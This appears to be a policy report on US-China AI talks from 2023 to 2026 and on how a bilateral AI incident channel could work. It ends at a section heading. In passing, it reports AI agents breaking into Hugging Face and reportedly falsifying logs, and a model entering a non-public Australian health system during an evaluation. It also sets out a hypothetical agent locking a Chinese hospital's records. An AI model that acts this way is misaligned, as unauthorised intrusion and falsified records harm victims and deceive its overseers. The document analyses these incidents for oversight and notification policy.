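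China's foreign ministry gave a milder account the next day, reported in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). According to the ministry, each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. It also took a "firm stance" on American restrictions against China in AI.

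In both accounts, the Chinese side objected to the export controls, but the accounts differ over how seriously it took safety. The ministry had reason to make the first meeting sound productive. The newspaper's sources spoke two years later, when the Trump administration was considering its own talks and former officials were warning it about Beijing's tactics.

The turn to chips is less surprising given who attended. The American side included the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning, for which the restrictions were a daily problem. The foreign ministry's list of participants includes neither country's military, although the two governments' next agreement concerned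 nuclear weapons.

American officials still disagree about whether the Chinese indifference was real. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks it was. In his view, Beijing cared about spreading AI through its economy, so American fears about extreme risks seemed abstract and not very relevant to China. He also told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese knew or cared so little, noting that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

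Later talks depend on whether Chinese leaders really thought runaway AI was a fantasy. If they did, a frightening enough system could change their minds. If they were pretending, they would probably keep using safety meetings to ask for chips.

### The Lima statement

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts, the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the statement was "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He helped produce the statement, so his assessment may be generous, but the Geneva talks had produced nothing comparable.

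The Lima statement covers only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders. A government could comply with the statement and still replace a watch officer like Stanislav Petrov, who recognised a false alarm in 1983, with an AI system that warns the president of an attack, as long as the president still gave the order to fire.

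The United States wanted this statement more than China did. The United States, Britain and France had already declared that humans would make any decision to use their nuclear weapons, and American officials had publicly urged China to do the same. China gave up little by agreeing, since the statement did not affect its chip supply or its civilian AI industry, and no leader wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war on its own. This probably explains why the two sides could agree on it six months after the disappointing talks in Geneva.

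A pledge that is easy to make can still be useful if it rules out something a rival fears. An American planner who worries that China might automate its retaliation now has a statement from Xi to the contrary, but no agreed way to check it. The presidents also did not define "human control" or name officials to work out what it means.

### The gap in 2025

Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks. He found its approach to AI "far more laissez-faire", and the team did not seem particularly interested. The two governments had held no further session on AI under Biden after Geneva, so the new administration inherited a written statement but no regular meetings.

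Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and concentrated on their trade war. The White House presented the result as a trade and economic deal. The Chinese commitments it listed first concerned fentanyl ingredients, export controls on rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers.

Many American policymakers also had a principled objection to talks. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among them for formal discussions with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-take-all race and thought the United States had to speed up to win it. On this view, negotiating with China is at best a waste of time. The objection is much stronger against agreements that would slow the United States down than against a hotline between the two governments.

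### Why did talks revive in spring 2026?

In spring 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

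On the Sunday before the trip, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those the two countries have in other fields. The official said the channel's form was still undecided. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

The two governments had different reasons to be alarmed. Washington had learned that a private American company could build something close to a weapon, and that the system might behave unpredictably. Beijing had learned that an American company had such a system and no Chinese company did. According to Remler, Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up. A shared fear of hacking is enough to explain the new interest in a channel. That interest does not show that Chinese leaders had come to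 share the American worry about AI escaping human control, which their delegates had dismissed in Geneva.

The mood was tense. In April the White House's science office had accused Chinese actors of large-scale campaigns to "distill" American models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities cheaply. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns. The Los Angeles Times also warned of a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. One of its examples, the cybersecurity negotiations under Obama, is weak, because in 2015 the United States promised not to do something it said it did not do, and gave up little else except a threat of sanctions.

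Chinese commentators later argued that the Trump administration asked for AI talks because it feared that China was getting ahead, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). But American officials were already discussing a channel in early May, ten weeks before the conference, so the partnerships could at most have added to the administration's interest in holding a meeting soon.

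### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Before the visit, Fudan University scholars asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the leaders could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical work on AI risks. The result was procedural. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* similarly describes an agreement to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue".

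The White House did not mention AI in its fact sheet on the summit. It listed new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of farm products a year. Neither government's account included the emergency channel that American officials had suggested the week before.

Trump may have agreed to AI talks even though the American fact sheet did not mention them. In July Reuters reported, citing several sources, that the two governments planned to discuss AI in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which passed on the Reuters report, also traced the plan to an agreement at the May summit. China's account was therefore essentially right, but anyone who relied on the fact sheet would not have known about the dialogue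 for two months.

### The New York session and the Washington summit

Trade negotiators finally resumed the talks. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of the two countries' economic consultations. The Chinese report of the meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its last sentence. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The foreign ministry had already called the Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue, so the two governments had in effect started again with different officials.

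*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the weekend to press for the incident channel. A Taiwanese newspaper adds that the two teams agreed on the channel that weekend and planned to meet again before the end of the year. If so, the trade negotiators had settled the matter a few days before the presidents announced it.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results on 26 September. According to the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November, and to establish a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz quotes nearly the same terms from the White House fact sheet, with "SI"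 in place of "AI".

This was more than either government had put in writing about AI since Lima, and Washington eventually stated it publicly. But the text commits the two sides only to talk and to set up a channel. It does not define an incident or specify what one side must tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details" and reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an attempt to make the calmer relationship outlast the two presidents' friendship.

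The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but only the American text uses it. Asked about this, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence". The name didn't affect anything of substance, but the episode shows that an American claim about what Xi agreed to can be stronger than anything the Chinese side will confirm, which is worth remembering when reading the claims from Shenzhen.

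Summing up the summit for Beijing, Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI talks and to prevent the technology's misuse (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Two days later, a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country dialogue meant that China had moved towards the American model of governing AI. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel, and described talks with Washington as an additional path and part of a stable relationship between the two countries (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The Chinese delegation had taken the same position on the UN's role in Geneva more than two years earlier.

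### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out Washington's expectations in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the AI Dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Comparing test methods would have been new, since the September text covered only exchanging views. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

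Outside experts expected modest results. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). He has a point about the lead. Sullivan's team had offered talks when Washington was anxious to stay ahead and Beijing suspected a trap. By late 2026 Washington felt secure in its lead, which made it easier for Trump to present talks at home as something other than a concession.

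Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the annual APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The meeting lasted an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. According to the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The White House had not yet published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the Chinese one.

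The strongest claims about AI came the next day, from Washington. Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions from the same interview:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
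- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different promises. Suppose a warship's AI shoots down an incoming missile without human approval because a human would be too slow. That would break the promise about "any military decisions", but the other two would probably allow it, since stopping one missile isn't a major operation. Or suppose a general orders an offensive and lets the AI choose the targets. The first promise forbids this, the second might, and the last permits it because a human launched the operation.

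"Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's word, "control". An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He supports the understanding, but thinks that without clear limits on what humans must decide, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

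According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's description, but it concerned AI in general and did not mention military operations. Most likely, the presidents discussed the matter, found that neither objected to the principle, and went no further. They would not have had time for much more in an hour that also had to cover Taiwan, trade, drugs and fraud.

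The understanding is a poor signal because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described what Xi accepted, but Xi has not put his name to it. A Chinese commander who automated a major operation would contradict Bessent's interview but not any Chinese document.

On the same day, Trump separately told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", since super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and reports that no details followed. It is unclear whether the guardrails include the understanding on military AI. Trump was describing a future step, whereas Bessent said the two presidents had already agreed.

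Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He may see no contradiction, since rules that two presidents make for themselves are not global. KJZZ also reports that he was under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

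The September agreement's only promise with a date was an AI exchange in November, and it is unclear whether the officials kept it. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese report on the New York session, says that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that their teams were preparing the agenda and participant list within the trade consultations, partly online. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, in a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The article argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had said he expected.

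The two governments could also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the November exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. That would be a generous reading, because the presidents had an hour to cover everything and testing methods are a subject for specialists.

A missed meeting date would be a worse sign than the lack of news about the incident channel. The hotline from the 2015 hacking agreement took more than a year to launch, so a channel that is not working after ten weeks is not late. A meeting is much easier to arrange, and delegations that were already exchanging drafts had few practical reasons to miss the date.

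The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. In September, Xinhua reported that each president intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. The State Department said in November that Xi would come, but Beijing had not confirmed it by 12 November, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). Trump has since told Fox News that the two will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

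Neither announcement mentioned AI. When Trump chose the venue in 2025, he said the summit would focus on cutting regulation, affordable energy and "pioneering new technologies", according to CBS News' *Trump announces plans to host 2026 G20 summit at his Doral resort*. He put Bessent, who leads the AI talks, in charge of the agenda, so Bessent is well placed to add them to it. Trade will also take up the presidents' time, because their tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

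### The commitments so far

| Date and place | Wording | Written or oral | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Government talks on AI risks | Written, both governments | One session, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, both governments | None known |
| May 2026, Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | Announced by China; absent from the White House fact sheet | Session in New York, 20 September 2026 |
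| September 2026, Washington | AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", next exchange in November | Written, both governments | Reportedly set for 27 November; unclear whether held |
| September 2026, Washington | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Written, both governments | Not known to be working |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | No "major military operation" launched without a human involved | Oral, from Bessent | No published text |
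| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Oral, from Trump | No details |

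## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They have not said publicly what counts as serious, who will send and receive the warnings, or what a government should do when it gets one. A working channel would also depend on AI companies telling their own governments quickly when something goes wrong. It would suit accidents that the other country can already see, such as an agent that disrupts a foreign hospital, but would work poorly for hidden discoveries, such as a way to break common encryption.

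### What is public

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. In November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that no public statement had set a threshold, named the staff or explained what should follow an alert.

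The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still misread a technical event as an attack. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, adds that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification. A government can keep quiet about an accident without penalty, so the design has to give it reasons to report one.

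### Who notices first?

The company that runs an AI system will often be the first to know when the system has done something wrong. American laboratories mostly run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can see what an agent is doing and stop it. They don't always act in time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

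Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers cannot monitor or shut down an agent running on someone else's computer, so the victim or the cloud company hosting the agent would probably notice an incident first. A channel that relied only on developers would carry more American notices than Chinese ones, even if both governments were equally honest, and Washington might mistake the difference for concealment. Both governments could reduce this problem by also accepting reports from victims and cloud companies.

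### Whom must a company tell?

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has at least part of such a system. California passed a reporting law for developers of the most powerful models in September 2025, and China brought in national rules on reporting cyber incidents that November.

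| | California's AI law | China's cyber incident rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful models | Operators of computer networks |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Incidents above a set grade of damage, whatever the cause |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |
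| Who receives it | The state's emergency office, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour case | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police |

A similar New York law, signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours. These deadlines may suit a regulator who wants to learn from accidents, but they are far too long for a warning between rival powers. The reports also go to state officials, who have no channel to Beijing.

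China's rules require faster reporting, but they apply to the operator of the damaged network rather than to the maker of the AI system. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American water utility, the company would have no clear duty to report it because its own network would be undamaged. The Chinese government might then hear about the break-in from the US government.

California's definition also may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. No injuries have been reported. The agents reportedly falsified logs, and the law covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. But it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it requires signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could argue either way, and settling the question could take longer than the channel allows.

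Governments could replace or supplement such laws with agreements with the few companies that build the most capable systems. These agreements would be quicker to write and easier to revise than statutes, but a company could leave them. Severe penalties for late reports would encourage compliance but might also make engineers consult lawyers before telling anyone. Pilots in the United States get some protection from penalties when they report their own unintentional mistakes. An AI scheme could likewise protect a company that reports within an hour, even if its first account turns out to be wrong. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the alert system will work well.

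### What should count as serious?

Once a report arrives, a government office must decide whether the event meets the notification threshold. Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

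The deliberate attacks Sisson describes would in practice be attacks by someone other than the two governments, since neither will announce its own operations. If a criminal gang used an American model against a Chinese bank, Washington could say so and help identify the gang. Bessent's phrase about each side's own models seems to cover this case. It less clearly covers a scenario in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024), in which China learns that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China might want to call Washington even though neither country built the system. The 1971 US-Soviet accidents agreement allowed for something similar by also covering unidentified objects detected by warning systems.

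Damage alone is a poor guide to which events need a warning. The purpose of the channel is to prevent misreading, so the threshold should depend mainly on whether the other side would notice the event and take it for an attack. Let *d* be the chance that the other side notices, *r* the amount by which a notice lowers the chance that it suspects an attack, *H* the harm of the crisis that would follow, and *K* what the notice costs the sender in secrets and embarrassment. Sending a notice makes sense if

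*d* × *r* × *H* > *K*.

Suppose a crisis would do 1,000 units of harm and sending a notice would do 20. If an AI agent wrecks a factory in Ohio, China has no reason to suspect an attack on itself, so *r* is zero and a notice gains nothing. An agent that gets into a Chinese air-defence network may break nothing, but China could take it for an attack. If the chance of discovery is 0.3 and a notice would lower the chance of suspicion by 0.5, the notice would prevent an expected 150 units of harm. These numbers are made up, but even large changes in them would not alter the ranking of the two incidents.

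Under the inequality, a government that thinks discovery unlikely will set *d* low and keep quiet. If the other side later finds the intrusion, the silence will look like guilt. The two governments could remove this calculation by listing systems for which any unauthorised entry requires a notice, even if it causes no damage. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. Such a list could also serve as the core of the threshold. It can name categories such as "nuclear command", so neither government has to say where its secret systems are.

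Whether an incident qualifies for the channel depends heavily on how the triggers are worded, as two cases from 2026 show. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. The table applies the proposed triggers to both cases and to three others.

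| Event | Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Could China take it for an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Australian health statistics, June 2026 | No | No | No |
| The same intrusion in a Chinese health service | Yes | No | Yes |
| An American agent disrupts a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
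| A laboratory finds a weakness in common cryptography | No | Not yet | Only if someone uses it |

Triolo's trigger, read literally, would require Washington to tell Beijing when American AI agents broke into an American company. China had some interest in that case because Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face, but it had little reason to think it was under attack. Chan's trigger would miss the third event, in which Chinese investigators find an American model inside a government health service. This is a strong argument for making unauthorised entry into a listed foreign system enough to require notification. Serious harm could remain a separate trigger.

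### Sending the message

Ruhl notes that the two governments could build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the leaders' telephone line or the defence link. Using an existing line would save time, but its problems would remain. Chinese officials did not take the American call on the defence link during the balloon incident. A defence ministry would also know little about an accident at a private laboratory, so civilian accidents need a line that can reach company engineers within minutes. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents. That would suit one of his scenarios, in which one country's defensive AI automatically responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates.

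Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Safety institutions employ people who can understand a company's report, but an institution set up for research may have no one on duty overnight. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have duty officers around the clock but no particular expertise in AI. The sensible arrangement is a permanent duty desk with engineers on call and a direct number for each major company. China's foreign ministry already gives its arms control department formal responsibility for AI, according to The Straits Times. In Washington, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, so the Americans have more to settle before anyone can answer a Chinese message.

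The first message should be short, because the sender will know little. Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A fixed form could add when the event began, which systems it affected, whether the company has stopped the agent, how the victim can cut it off, and whom to call. If its fields were numbered, officials in both countries could read it without waiting for a translation. The sender should not claim more certainty than it has, since a mistaken claim that an agent has stopped would make later messages harder to believe.

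The receiver must also know that the message is real. AI can now imitate voices well, which is one more reason to prefer written messages to spoken ones. A digital signature can authenticate a written message. The sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. But someone who stole the secret key could send a false report of an accident or attack, so the two offices should be able to confirm an urgent message over a second route, such as an embassy. They should test both routes every week.

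### Answering it, and telling the leaders

An acknowledgement should mean only that the message has arrived. If it also meant that the receiver accepted the sender's account, officials would wait for permission before sending one. Chinese officials tend to stay silent until their leaders have settled on a position, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by The Straits Times, warns that this can take days. The channel could send a receipt automatically, and within an hour a duty officer could ask questions from a list that both sides approved in advance, such as whether the AI agent is still running or whether it entered other networks. The officer could do this without stating a position.

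The receiving government should also be able to start the exchange. If a Chinese ministry finds an unfamiliar American AI agent in its network, it will want to ask Washington about it before drawing conclusions. A right to ask also gives the sender a reason to report accidents promptly, since reporting one before being asked looks better than confirming it afterwards.

Sisson told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. For smaller incidents, it is usually better not to involve them, because early reports are the least reliable and a president who hears them may feel obliged to comment. But Freeman's description suggests that a substantive answer from Beijing may need the leaders' approval anyway. The two sides could agree that duty officers will handle factual questions and leave questions of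 blame to the leaders, who would be notified automatically only when an incident involves a system on the agreed list.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company tests an AI agent overnight, and the agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Staff lose access to patient records, and the hospital sends ambulances elsewhere. The company notices the connection and stops the agent after twenty minutes, but the records stay locked and nobody in China yet knows the cause.

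Under the Chinese rules, the hospital has to report within one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure and probably within four if it does not. The California law gives the company 24 hours if it recognises an imminent danger to life, but its engineers may see only a network address and miss the danger. If the company uses all the time it has, Chinese investigators will have most of a day to find American software and form a theory about it. They will probably suspect a US cyberattack first, because China's foreign ministry already calls the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*).

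After the 2001 aircraft collision, Beijing became much harder to talk to once it had publicly adopted its pilot's account. In the hospital case, Washington would want its message to arrive before Beijing publicly commits to an explanation, which probably means within about four hours. The company would then have perhaps an hour to tell the government, and the office perhaps another hour to decide. Domestic law should base its reporting deadline on the time the foreign victim needs, but it currently doesn't.

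The company's lawyers might object that sending a notice admits fault. The two governments could agree in advance that a notice admits no legal liability, much as the US-Soviet commission let each side correct a problem without conceding a breach. They could leave compensation to separate talks.

Saying nothing would be a bad gamble for American officials, even though the agent has stopped and the Chinese may never trace it. The hospital's records probably show where the connection came from, so *d* is high, and the Chinese already have part of the secret. A channel also makes silence more suspicious, as the Bayes example showed. The company may know how to unlock the patient records, and patients could be harmed while officials debate.

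The first notice would say that an American company's agent had entered the hospital's network without authority, that the company had stopped it, and that engineers were available. The Chinese office would acknowledge receipt, pass the technical details to the hospital and ask whether the agent had entered any other Chinese network. The company might not know yet. Over the following days China would want the agent's activity records. The company could remove details of how its model works, but it would have to leave in the list of places the agent went so that China could check what it had been told.

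### A weakness in shared cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and they did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists attack by quantum computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to those standards three days earlier.

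Washington told at least one other government more than it told the public. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, however, and there is no public sign that Washington briefed Beijing.

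The discovery meets the first American proposal's test for using the incident channel, since it plainly matters for national security. But the discovery is hard to call an incident, because no AI system had entered anyone's network. China also had nothing to misread, because a discovery inside an American laboratory leaves no trace in Chinese computers.

Washington would also have to decide what to include in a notice. Naming the algorithms would help Chinese banks and hospitals protect themselves, but it would also show Chinese codebreakers where to look. They could then attack anyone who had not yet switched algorithms, including Americans. If Washington withheld the names, Beijing would learn little that the NSA had not already announced publicly. In the inequality, *d* and *r* are both small and *K* is very large.

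The NSA would also have a conflict of interest as the judge in this case. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reason to keep such a weakness to itself for a while. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Chinese officials may suspect that the Americans used the weaknesses before announcing them. An American assurance could not settle this, because reading encrypted messages may leave no evidence that either side could show.

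A Chinese laboratory would face a similar problem. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the government within two days, and forbid people to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If regulators applied these rules to a mathematical weakness, the laboratory could not warn the Americans itself, and Beijing would have to weigh the same trade-off as Washington.

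Public warnings are a better tool here. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher, because no system in use was at risk. After the more dangerous discovery in December, the US government and the companies told everyone to move to new standards without explaining the attack. Such a warning gives Chinese and American defenders the same instruction. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse said 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so many users already have the remedy.

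The incident channel could still serve two modest purposes. Washington could tell Beijing about such an announcement a few hours ahead, so that Chinese officials did not first hear of it from reporters. Either side could also report evidence that someone was exploiting the weakness, for example to forge software updates in both countries. That would be an incident in the ordinary sense, with victims who need to know who was responsible.

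The discovery also affects the channel's security. An attacker who could forge digital signatures could forge a notice of an accident. The two governments should use post-quantum signatures from the start, or follow the 1963 hotline, which was encrypted with random tapes that each side delivered through its embassy and used only once. Single-use keys are inconvenient, but their secrecy does not depend on a mathematical problem that an AI might solve.

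### Would alerts do more harm than good?

*Alerts reveal capabilities.* If the United States reports that an American AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, China learns that an American model can do this, and Trump does not want to open up American work to a competitor. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how it protects sensitive information, and Chan suggests starting with technical details that reveal little.

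But in an accident abroad, the victim already holds much of the evidence. The notice adds an explanation, a contact and a way to stop the damage, and it can leave out how the model gained access. The objection is much stronger against reports of discoveries and near misses inside a laboratory. Ruhl suggests an agreement could also require notice of major training runs. That would reveal plans the other side could not otherwise see, and including it now could lose the channel its support in both capitals.

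*A false alert could cover an attack.* A government could break into a hospital on purpose and then report an accident, hoping the victim would delay its response. It could also confess to one intrusion to distract from ten others.

The best protection against deception is to bar senders from asking victims to lower their defences. The Chinese hospital would still disconnect the agent, search its network and keep the evidence. The sender would have to list every network the agent had entered, and an omission discovered later would be strong evidence of bad faith. A deceptive sender would gain a few hours before any retaliation, but that matters little for a hospital because China could still respond the next week.

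A few hours could matter a great deal if the target were a nuclear command system, so neither side could safely rely on a notice in that case. This is a good reason to pair the channel with Sisson's proposal that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The rule would not prevent accidents, but a government that had accepted it would find it harder to explain away an attack as an AI agent's own decision.

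*The other country would ignore alerts if it received too many.* Suppose companies reported a thousand events a year, and five of them could look like an attack to the other country. If the office forwarded everything, only one message in two hundred would matter. If it forwarded only events that touched the other country, there might be forty, and one in eight would matter. A stricter filter would raise that share further, but if it rejected one of the five, the other country would have no warning of a real incident.

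Two levels of message would ease this problem. Urgent notices would cover entry into listed systems and serious harm in the other country, and would alert someone at any hour. Lesser events would go into a monthly summary for engineers on both sides. The summary would also give the two offices regular practice with each other's forms and terms, which the 2015 hacking hotline seems to have lacked. If most urgent notices proved trivial, the offices could raise the threshold at their next meeting. They should start with a threshold that is slightly too low, because an office will notice needless alerts but may never learn of the ones it should have received.

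## What can each side show the other without giving away its secrets?

The United States and China can publish their military AI policies, announce exercises and compare testing methods without revealing much that would help the other in a war. Proving that they keep their promises is harder. To show that humans control its nuclear weapons, a government would have to open up some of its most secret systems. A rival can still collect partial evidence, and it could collect more if both governments promised actions that outsiders can observe.

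### Why openness can be dangerous

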